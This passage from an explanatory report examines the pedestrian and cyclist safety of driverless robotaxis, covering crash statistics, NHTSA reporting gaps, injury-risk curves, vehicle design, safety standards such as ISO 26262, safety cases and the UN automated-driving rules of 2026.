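That comparison mixes units. The national figure counts deaths and includes freeways, while the fleet record counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the miles they drove.

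In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. A count that ignores fault has to include this crash, just as the human figure includes drivers who were waiting at red lights, and each fatal crash raises the upper bound.

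| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate is below the human rate of 2.2 with one fatal crash, but slightly above it with two. One more crash could therefore undo the conclusion that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, and the count of one is a minimum because the company publishes no separate count. Waymo's rate is probably lower than the human rate, given the large drop in serious injuries, but the data on deaths alone are not enough to establish this.

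Autonomous fleets have driven too few miles to show much about pedestrian deaths. Pedestrians make up nearly a fifth of US road deaths, or about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death. At its current 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about six more years to reach that total.

A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash falls outside the period and places covered by the 271.3 million miles. If Waymo adds Dallas to its totals, it will have to include this death as well as the miles driven there.

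### Other operators and the gaps in federal data

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds, but not to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so a comparable crash rate cannot be calculated for Zoox. They counted 10 Zoox crashes through 2024 that a person might have reported to police, compared with 89 for Waymo and 50 for Cruise, but these counts mostly reflect how much each company drove. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, after the study period, and calculating its crash rate would also require mileage data. Baidu's robotaxis drive mainly in China, where the order does not apply.

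*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated crash rates in San Francisco using mileage that companies had reported to California regulators. It compared the driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers, who may be a fairer standard than all drivers. But the data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and about three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Human drivers would be expected to injure a pedestrian less than once over either distance. The paper also grouped crashes involving cyclists and scooter riders with collisions between vehicles, so readers can't see them separately.

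The federal reports are also easy to misread. Waymo marks a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise marked its cars as having a remote one. Jang shows that searching the 2021 to 2024 reports only for "none" would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Companies file duplicates, so 3,773 filings came down to 2,668 separate incidents on public roads. They also write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle did the hitting, but when Jang had a language model read the descriptions, it identified this in only 7.

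Waymo's release notes (2025) explain that crash-reporting rules changed in June 2025. Companies now have to report a crash without injuries only if it caused over $1,000 of damage, involved only one vehicle, or involved the automated vehicle hitting something. Minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one may therefore go unreported. Counts of minor crashes before and after the change are not comparable, and no benchmark for human drivers has the same asymmetry. The change does not affect the reporting of injury crashes, so the pedestrian and cyclist figures still hold.

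#### Avride

Without mileage, crash reports can show what kinds of crashes a fleet has, but not its crash rate. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One person had a minor injury. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat who also failed to prevent the crash.

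On 20 August, NHTSA received a recall from Avride covering 223 vehicles whose software could make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride was to update them all by the end of the month. The crash reports revealed a pattern and led to a repair, but they can't show whether Avride's cars crash more often than human drivers. Sixteen crashes would be alarming in 1 million miles and much less so in 20 million. Avride says its incidents per mile have fallen steadily, but outsiders can't check that unless it publishes its mileage. The faults NHTSA described involve vehicles and objects, but a car that doesn't slow for a stopped vehicle gives little reason for confidence that it would slow for a pedestrian.

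### Why a fleet rate cannot measure the filter

A fleet's crash rate measures the whole service. Waymo's cars have no human driver who might drink or text, and they don't speed the way some human drivers do. They carry lidar, use detailed maps, can get advice from a remote worker, and drive only where the company has approved. Any of these could prevent a pedestrian crash before a safety filter had an unsafe action to reject.

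A fleet's crash count doesn't show how many crashes its safety filter prevented. Suppose a fleet has 7 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If the planner alone would have had 8, the filter prevented one and hardly matters. If the planner alone would have had 50, the filter prevented 43, and removing it would injure dozens of people over the same distance.

Cicchino could estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking because the same car models existed with and without it. No driverless fleet is publicly known to have run with its filter switched off, and none should on public streets. Comparing a fleet before and after a change to the filter would be safer but very slow. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo has a pedestrian injury crash about once every ten weeks, so a year would provide only about five to compare, and the planner, the maps and the cities would be changing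 too. A company could learn more by replaying each of the filter's interventions in simulation without the filter and counting how many would have ended in a collision, but others would know the results only if the company published them.

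## Injury research and the design of vehicles for people outside them

Such a replay would also need a way to measure the benefit of interventions that slowed a car without stopping it. Risk curves from injury research provide one by relating impact speed to the chance of an injury of a given severity.

### How speed becomes injury

Monfort and Mueller (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), present a recent US curve in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They studied 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. They had medical records and an estimated impact speed for each crash. Some estimates came from the vehicle's data recorder, others from experts who simulated the crash until the contact points matched the physical evidence.

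Databases like these contain too many severe crashes, because mild ones often go unrecorded. Monfort and Mueller therefore gave each crash a weight to match national figures. The 39 crashes with only minor injuries counted as about 94, for example. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the weighted crashes. For an average adult and an average vehicle, with speed in km/h, it is

chance of serious or fatal injury = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (speed − 42.79)))

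Each extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of such an injury by about 2.5. The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for moderate and fatal injuries. A moderate injury might be a concussion, and a serious injury might be a broken bone that protrudes from the skin.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph | 11% | 3% | under 0.1% |
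| 14 mph | 27% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 17 mph | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 25 mph | 62% | 33% | 3% |
| 40 mph | 92% | 82% | 35% |

Braking from 17 to 6 mph, roughly what the Waymo did in Santa Monica, cuts the risk of serious injury from 13% to 3%. The attentive driver in Waymo's model would have hit the girl at 14 mph, reducing the risk only to 9%. Ordinary drivers also tend to slow only a little before a crash. In German crash records cited in the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), cars slowed by an average of about 4 mph before hitting a pedestrian.

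These percentages don't apply directly to a nine-year-old, because the curve excludes everyone under 16. The curve is also unreliable at low speeds, because people rarely report harmless bumps at walking pace to the police and an S-shaped curve never falls to zero. The Road Safety Foundation warns that this underreporting makes an earlier British curve exaggerate the risk below about 15 mph. The true risk at 6 mph is probably below 3%.

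Estimates of the risk of death vary more than those of severe injury. An older curve from the AAA Foundation, based on US crashes in the 1990s, reaches a 10% risk of severe injury at 16 mph, close to the 15 mph in the newer curve. But it reaches a 10% risk of death at 23 mph, compared with 31 mph in the newer curve.

Older people are much more likely to be seriously injured at a given impact speed. Monfort and Mueller's formula puts the risk of serious injury at 17 mph at 9% for a 25-year-old and 29% for a 75-year-old. The 75-year-old's risk reaches 10% at about 8 mph.

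The height of the vehicle's front matters more as speed rises. At 15 mph, the risk of serious injury is about 9% with a typical car and 11% with a typical pickup, whose bonnet edge is 33 centimetres higher. At 35 mph, the risk is 52% with the car and 91% with the pickup. A low front tends to catch the legs and roll the person onto the bonnet, while a high one hits the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle can run them over.

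Monfort and Mueller's data included too few deaths to confirm that vehicle height affects the risk of dying. A much larger review, *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (2025), provides better evidence. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) says its researchers gathered data on more than 680,000 collisions over 35 years. A child was 82% more likely to die if hit by an SUV or other light truck than if hit by a passenger car. *Young children 'twice as likely to die if hit by SUV'* (Carey, 2025) reports that the increase was 44% for all pedestrians and cyclists and 130% for children under 10.

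IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* explains that a vehicle's weight matters less than its height, because even a small car vastly outweighs a person. The heavy battery in an electric robotaxi is therefore a smaller concern for pedestrians than the shape of the vehicle's front.

Researchers disagree more about the risk to cyclists. The Road Safety Foundation cites a German analysis that puts the 10% risk of serious injury at 27 mph for a cyclist aged 39 and 18 mph for a pedestrian aged 46, and an Australian review that puts it at about 12 mph for both. The German researchers suggest that helmets and fitness protect cyclists, and that many cyclists' injuries come from falling to the ground. They also measured closing speed, which includes the cyclist's own movement. A car at 17 mph and a cyclist riding towards it at 10 mph have a closing speed of 27 mph. For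 that reason, the researchers' employer, the safety equipment maker Autoliv, recommends limits of 20 to 25 km/h (12 to 16 mph) where cars meet cyclists.

### Driving slowly where people may appear

Slowing down in advance shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact that still occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car with the 0.3-second latency and 7 m/s² braking used in earlier examples.

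| Speed before braking | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury | Time to drive 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 25 mph | 33% | 7.5 s |
| 25 mph | 17 mph | 14% | 8.9 s |
| 20 mph | 5 mph | 3% | 11.2 s |
| 15 mph | none | none | 14.9 s |

The Road Safety Foundation's expert panel recommended limiting traffic to 10 mph around schools and 20 mph wherever cars mix with pedestrians or cyclists. In the studies it reviewed, pedestrians faced the 10% risk at speeds of 12 to 18 mph, and the panel chose round numbers to avoid implying too much precision. Driving at 20 mph instead of 25 adds a little over two seconds per 100 metres, which is a small delay near a school but adds up across a city.

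Results from real streets are consistent with this. Monfort and Mueller cite a review of 40 European cities in which crashes, injuries and deaths fell after the cities adopted a 30 km/h limit. They also cite Boston, where lowering the default limit from 30 to 25 mph cut speeding above 35 mph by 29% but speeding above 25 mph by only 3%. Because human drivers only partly obey a new limit and an ADS can follow it exactly, the same limit should protect people more when it applies to a driverless fleet.

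That requires the developer to program the car to obey. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petition, which the agency received on 23 September, links to three social media videos. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries but counts four incidents, which seem to be the three videos and the petition itself.

The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, though Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that this figure includes vehicles not yet in service. By early December, NHTSA had not announced whether it would open a defect investigation, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls its review of the petition a probe. The agency has until about 21 January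 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

A school-zone speed limit with fixed hours is one of the easier rules for a safety filter to enforce, because the filter needs only a map, a clock and the car's speed. Limits that apply only when a beacon flashes or children are present are harder to enforce, because the filter must also detect the beacon or the children.

### Staying away at certain times

An operator can also keep its cars off a street. This removes the risk from its own cars even if their perception is poor, and companies already do it when they choose which roads and weather to serve. Closing the streets around schools for 45 minutes each morning and afternoon on 180 school days would total 270 hours, or 3% of the year.

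The loss of coverage is larger than 3% suggests, since those are busy hours and some passengers are going to the school. The car could drop them off a block away, but then children would have to walk further beside traffic. Human drivers, who on Waymo's figures hit pedestrians more often, may also take the trips that the fleet refuses. No published trials seem to measure the net effect, so the case for such closures depends on the cars doing worse than human drivers in a particular setting. Driving near school buses in Austin might be such a setting, but Waymo would need to release its failure rate for anyone to tell.

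### Sensors close to the body

A sensor on the roof cannot detect a toddler crouching against the bumper. Waymo and Zoox therefore mount sensors around the edges of their vehicles to cover the nearby ground. There is some evidence from ordinary cars that sensing the area close to a vehicle prevents crashes. Cicchino found that rear cameras reduced reversing crashes by 17%, and that cars with a camera, parking sensors and automatic rear braking had 78% fewer. Most of those crashes involved vehicles or objects, so the benefit to pedestrians may differ.

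The large gap between those results also suggests that detection helps much more when the car acts on it. In the San Francisco crash, a side camera had the woman's legs in view while the car dragged her.

The space under the car is harder for sensors to cover. In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat that had gone under the car while it was stopped. A camera under the floor would soon get dirty, and every leaf or plastic bag it detected could delay the car. An operator can reduce those delays by checking under the car only before it moves off, when waiting a second or two does little harm.

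### Lower and softer fronts

If the car is going to hit someone, its shape and stiffness decide part of the outcome. A softer surface helps by stopping the head over a longer distance:

average deceleration = speed² / (2 × stopping distance)

A head that strikes a bonnet at 25 mph and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at about 127 times the acceleration of gravity. If it stops over 10 centimetres, the figure falls to about 64. An active bonnet provides some of that extra distance. Sensors in the bumper detect the impact with the legs, and a spring or small explosive charge lifts the rear of the bonnet away from the hard parts below before the head arrives. Several carmakers sell cars with active bonnets. In 2012 Volvo added an external airbag that covered the base of the windscreen, and the delivery company Nuro designed a driverless van with an airbag across its front.

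Neither device suits every vehicle. Mueller and Jermakian (2026), in *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing*, examined crashes in Michigan from 2015 to 2024. With short and medium-height vehicles, head injuries came mainly from the bonnet and windscreen. With the tallest SUVs and pickups, the grille, headlights and front edge of the bonnet commonly injured both head and torso. Lifting the rear of the bonnet would do little to protect someone whose head hits the grille. A tall vehicle needs a soft bumper as well as a soft front face, because leg injuries were frequent even with the tallest vehicles.

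Simulations help to separate the effects of a vehicle's shape from those of its speed, which is difficult with real crashes. *Effects of Vehicle Speed, Category, and Front-End Design on Full-Body Injury Risks* describes 243 simulated impacts with a man of average size, using 81 front shapes at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. Speed was the strongest predictor of injury. *A Study on Influence of Minivan Front-End Design and Impact Velocity* compared three minivans, whose body style is closer to that of some newer robotaxis. One minivan produced clearly higher chest-injury risks than the other two, especially above 30 km/h. Between the other two, speed mattered more than the choice of van.

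A fleet that rarely hits anyone above 15 mph gains less from a better front than one that operates on fast roads. Unlike a filter, a soft front works even when the software has detected nothing. It also adds no delay to a trip. However, an operator that buys ready-made cars has to accept the front the carmaker designed, and an airbag or active bonnet needs repair after each use. Soft fronts also protect only people who meet the front of the vehicle, so a cyclist who hits a door gets no benefit.

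### Doors and stopping places

A parked robotaxi can injure a cyclist if a passenger opens a door without looking behind. A cyclist riding at 6 m/s (13 mph) who takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If the door opens when the cyclist is closer than that, the cyclist must swerve into traffic or hit it. The passenger also needs about a second to respond to a warning, so the sensors should detect the cyclist at least 18 metres back.

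Waymo's cars use sound and an on-screen message to warn passengers of approaching cyclists, who can be hit by an opening door. Euro NCAP has tested cars for this danger since 2023. A warning works only if the passenger heeds it. Briefly holding the door shut would protect the cyclist better and delay the passenger about three seconds each time a cyclist passed, but passengers must be able to override the lock in a fire. There is little public evidence of how many injuries either method prevents. In 2025 a cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger in San Francisco had opened a door into her path and that the warning system had failed.

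She also alleged that the car had stopped where it should not have. A car stopped in a bicycle lane forces cyclists into faster traffic, and its doors open into their path. The remedy is to mark safe stopping places on the map and let the car stop only there. If the nearest one is 50 metres away, most passengers can walk there in about 36 seconds, but a wheelchair user may find that distance much harder. The Washington Post reported that Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. That total shows that the company needed to choose stopping places better, but not how often its cars blocked cyclists, because it covers all kinds of parking offence.

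### Staying still after contact

The risk curves describe people who are upright when a vehicle hits them. Someone already on the ground is in far more danger at the same speed, because the wheels or underbody can crush the head or chest. In *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues (2021) studied 2,452 people in Japan who were hit by vehicles while lying in the road, 797 of whom died. Even speeds of 10 to 20 km/h (6 to 12 mph) were associated with much higher odds of death. The Cruise car in San Francisco reached 7.7 mph, within that range, as it dragged the woman.

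The people in the Japanese records differ from those a car has just knocked down, and police may never hear about the luckiest cases. But the mechanism is the same, which supports a rule that after any contact with what may be a person, the car should keep its brakes on until someone has checked around and beneath it. Cruise adopted a version of this rule in its 2023 recall, and the Waymo in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until a remote worker directed it to the kerb.

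A car that waits after a collision may block a lane for several minutes, which could hold up an ambulance. Waymo has recently had about one pedestrian injury crash every ten weeks, so these waits would hardly affect its service. False alarms would cause more disruption, since a car that mistook a pothole or a thrown bottle for a collision would also wait. A remote worker could release the car sooner if its cameras covered the ground near the wheels.

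### Lights and displays that signal intent

Pedestrians sometimes look for a nod or a wave from the driver before they cross. A driverless car has no driver to give one, so developers have tried using lights, symbols and text instead. Waymo's roof display can show that the car is yielding to a pedestrian or that a passenger is about to get out. Mercedes-Benz has permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lamps that show when its automated system is driving, but not what the car will do next.

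In a 2017 trial, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings fitted a van with a display showing pedestrians whether to cross. Many participants thought driverless cars would need such displays. But most seemed to decide based on their distance from the van, as they would with any other vehicle, so the display probably made little difference.

People can also learn to trust a display too much. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah et al., 2022), 60 people each made 50 crossings in a simulator that projected a street around them. On some approaches, a display lit up when the car yielded. Twice, the display lit up but the car kept going, and the first time, 35% of participants walked into the road. People also crossed earlier when the display normally came on before the car started to slow, which saves time but removes their safety margin if the signal is wrong.

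The meaning of a signal can be unclear even when the display works. A green light on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is about to go. Bazilinskyy and colleagues found this ambiguity in online surveys in 2019. People generally understood text better, but young children and anyone who doesn't know the language can't read it. A message such as "walk" can also mislead if two people are waiting and the car has detected only one of them, or if a second car is coming in the next lane.

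A display that shows only what the car is doing, such as "stopping", avoids telling pedestrians to do something the car can't guarantee is safe. Braking early and stopping well short of the crossing gives pedestrians much the same information. It delays the passenger by a second or two, but it helps people who never look at the display.

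## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Most of the protections described so far are a developer's own choice. Engineering standards explain how to justify such choices, and laws determine whether anyone outside the company must approve the justification. The standards are mostly voluntary, although carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers.

### What the main standards cover

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers faults such as a broken wire, a software bug or a brake controller that restarts while the car is moving. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and set a safety goal for each. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the standard also encourages them to trace every requirement to a test.

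ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, either because the system isn't good enough for the situation or because someone misuses it in a way the developer could have foreseen. The one-second wait before braking in Tempe is an example, because the software did what Uber had designed it to do. Engineers look for conditions that expose such weaknesses, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They can redesign the system for the dangerous conditions they know about, but they can only keep searching for the rest. If a test fleet drives a million miles without encountering a new one, then by the rule of three, new ones could still turn up to three times per million miles, or 12 times a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

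ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to machine learning. A developer has to specify what the training and test data must contain, and argue that the model's remaining errors are acceptable. The data for a pedestrian detector should include many children, because the research detectors described earlier missed them far more often than adults. The document doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

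UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover the whole driving system. UL 4600, a 2020 US standard written mainly by Koopman, sets out what a safety case should address. It includes long lists of topics, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives more guidance on designing and testing the system. Neither document sets a crash rate that counts as safe enough.

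Moller and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are poorly suited to modern driving software. Both standards assume that a system behaves predictably and that engineers can trace how it works, but learned planners often violate these assumptions. This is one reason to have a simpler system supervise the planner.

### How engineers assign integrity levels

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A rating of 4 means more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, and a rating of 3 means fewer than nine in ten people could avoid the harm.

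The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. The ratings in this table are examples, because each developer assigns its own.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
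|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes don't respond with a pedestrian ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The car brakes hard for no reason with another car behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| The door warning fails as a cyclist approaches | 2 | 2 | 3 | A |

A fault in an ordinary car gets a lower rating when the driver can correct it. In a driverless car, avoiding harm may depend on the pedestrian jumping out of the way, so the same fault can need a higher rating.

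A higher level means stricter design methods, more thorough testing and more independent review. For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. At that rate, the fleet in the earlier examples, which drives about 267,000 hours a week, would have at most one such failure every seven years on average. ISO 26262 sets no equivalent rate for software errors. ISO 21448 covers cases where a detector misses a pedestrian even though nothing has malfunctioned.

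### A strict supervisor over a less strict planner

Nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to ASIL D by the usual methods. ISO 26262 lets engineers avoid having to do so by dividing an ASIL D requirement between two parts of the system. Both parts can be ASIL B, one can be C and the other A, or one can be D while the other needs only quality management.

The last of these divisions suits a safety filter. Moller and colleagues describe designs in which a formally verified ASIL D supervisor checks an uncertified planner, so that engineers can seek approval for the whole system.

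The division is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to rule out any single event that could disable both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and any failure in one that could spread to the other. For example, a planner that overloads a shared computer could leave the supervisor no time to run. Moller and colleagues prevented that by giving their supervisor its own processor.

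But their design assumes that the supervisor receives its detected objects and forecasts from the main driving software, so it would miss any pedestrian that software missed. Messages between the two computers also sometimes arrived late when the network was busy. To keep the ASIL D claim, engineers would have to develop everything the supervisor relies on, including perception, to the same level, or give it a separate way to detect obstacles.

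A second detection program that uses the same lidar solves only part of the problem, because the lidar would also need the higher integrity level and even a perfect lidar cannot detect a child behind a van. The lidar has no fault there, so engineers analysing shared faults under ISO 26262 could conclude that the two programs are independent even though both miss the child. They therefore need to repeat the analysis for the limits covered by ISO 21448, such as fog, glare and blocked views.

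### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. One of these might be that the car does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle.

As it stands, that claim is false for any useful car, because a child can run out too late for even a slow car to stop. The developer therefore has to state a speed and a warning time. At 15 mph (6.7 m/s), with a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², rearranging the earlier formula for the highest fully safe speed gives:

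warning time = speed / braking + latency = 6.7 / 7 + 0.3 ≈ 1.3 seconds

The claim is now that, on dry streets in daylight, the car stops in time for anyone who becomes visible at least 1.3 seconds before entering its path. It depends on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays at or below 15 mph wherever something could hide a person | Speed records from streets with parked vehicles | The software may not recognise every hiding place |
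| The software detects the person within 0.1 seconds of their coming into view | Track runs with adult and child dummies, and recordings of real streets | People vary more than dummies, and recordings may contain few running children |
| The brakes respond within another 0.2 seconds | Timing measurements with the computers fully loaded | A rare delay may exceed the longest one measured |
| The car slows at 7 m/s² or more | Brake tests and a check of grip during the drive | Wet leaves or a metal cover can reduce grip within a few metres |

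Showing that the car detects pedestrians reliably would take many tests. If it detected a child dummy in 300 runs out of 300, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still be 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a miss, and the bound would still apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

All four sub-claims have to hold at once, so their chances of failure add up. If each fails in at most 1% of cases, the whole branch fails in at most 4%, whether or not the failures are independent. A small error in one sub-claim can also narrow the main claim. For example, if the road allows braking of only 5 m/s², the car needs 1.6 seconds of warning instead of 1.3.

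The branch also needs a claim about people who appear too late. With half a second of warning, a car travelling at 15 mph would still hit the person at 12 mph. At that speed, an average adult has about a 7% risk of serious injury on Monfort and Mueller's curve. The developer would have to estimate how often people appear this late and argue that the resulting injuries are acceptably rare. Measurements can support the estimate, but deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement.

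A reviewer can test the branch against known crashes. In Santa Monica, the girl came from behind a vehicle in a queue, so a speed rule that covered only parked vehicles would have let the car continue at 17 mph. The first sub-claim would have failed, and brake testing could not have revealed the failure.

### Waymo's criteria and the trouble with averages

Waymo applies 12 criteria before it releases important software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle. *Safe to Deploy*, the company's announcement, says they test whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will drive and reduces known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board judge whether the remaining risk is within targets the company set in advance. The announcement doesn't give those targets, so an outsider can't tell how close a release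 came to failing.

The release criteria and the safety case share a goal, which Waymo calls the absence of unreasonable risk. But a release decision has to combine many results, and Waymo judges its collision tests by groups of scenarios. A group of 200 simulations in which a pedestrian emerges from cover could therefore pass even if the car hit one child whom the model of an attentive driver would have avoided. But in the worked branch of the safety case, that collision would be a reason to re-examine the sub-claims.

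Koopman has long argued that a good average safety record is not enough. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 deaths over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians, and a driverless fleet causes 50 deaths over the same distance, 30 of them pedestrians. The fleet has halved total deaths but killed 50% more pedestrians. Koopman also wants developers to show that their cars don't drive in ways that would be negligent in a person, and that dangerous patterns get fixed even when the overall crash rate is good. The school-bus recall was a fix of this kind, made without any known collisions.

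Waymo's own crash figures show no such shift of risk to pedestrians overall, and the company agrees that no single measure can establish safety. Demanding statistical proof for every group of people is also impossible. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 independent groups, tests at the usual 5% level would still flag at least one group by chance 64% of the time. A better use of Koopman's argument is to decide in advance which groups and behaviours matter most, such as children near school buses, and to investigate each failure there regardless of the average.

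### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) says such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

To show this, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the draft, says these procedures include regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. The authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

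After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them. Each vehicle must also record safety data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

The draft leaves a lot to the manufacturer. Sidley says it sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology, so a developer doesn't have to fit a safety filter. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs also lets manufacturers choose and explain their own method for the comparison with a careful driver, and doesn't presume that any method is better than another. Waymo could presumably offer its model of an attentive driver, and an authority would then have to decide whether it matters that the model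 starts only when the emergency begins.

#### What the rules mean for people outside the car

The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This protects a pedestrian on a crossing, but the requirement is less clear when a child runs out from behind a van, since a developer could argue that the car didn't cause the crash. The draft also requires that if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". That seems to rule out a design like Uber's, which slowed only gently once a collision was unavoidable.

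According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts noted in May 2026 that an annex lists behaviours of pedestrians and cyclists. Such a list helps an authority check whether a manufacturer has tested enough situations. But without numerical requirements, the rules can't specify how early a car must detect a child.

An earlier EU rule shows why the choice of tests matters. A draft of the rule allowed driverless cars in cities, but the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained in its feedback that the tests focused mainly on other vehicles. Under the UN rules, an authority can ask for more tests with pedestrians, but pedestrians' protection depends on whether it does.

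The drafting group is still working on several relevant gaps. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that identifies requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa. Another paper raises open questions about the stopped state that a vehicle seeks after a collision, which was involved in Cruise's most serious failure. A third suggests considering rules for remote assistance and for what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't come.

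Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reconstruct after a crash. The Netherlands proposes regulating AI through company procedures, without specific tests for each AI product or new approvals for model updates. But an update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's did before the school-bus recall. The group expects to finish its final draft amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

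#### When the rules take effect, and where

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, is a template that each country can turn into national law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is expected to adopt Regulation No. 185 soon after the vote, and Japan and South Korea are likely to follow.

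Regulation No. 185 was not in force in early December 2026, because countries still had time to object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months, until the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. This is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

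The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement. A country that decides it can't adopt such a regulation has to give the forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

### Approval before launch and correction afterwards

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU already has its own rule for driverless vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer's documents must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users throughout its life.

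In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software before launch. The standards mostly cover equipment and physical performance, such as the pedestrian braking test in FMVSS 127, and were not written for cars without drivers. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and put it into commercial service on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), opened the same day, examines how far that certification relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply to such a vehicle. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and does not concern how well they avoid pedestrians.

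The main federal tools (crash reports, defect investigations and recalls) therefore apply after launch. This lets companies introduce safer technology quickly and doesn't require officials to predict every failure, but a fault may go unnoticed until it injures a pedestrian.

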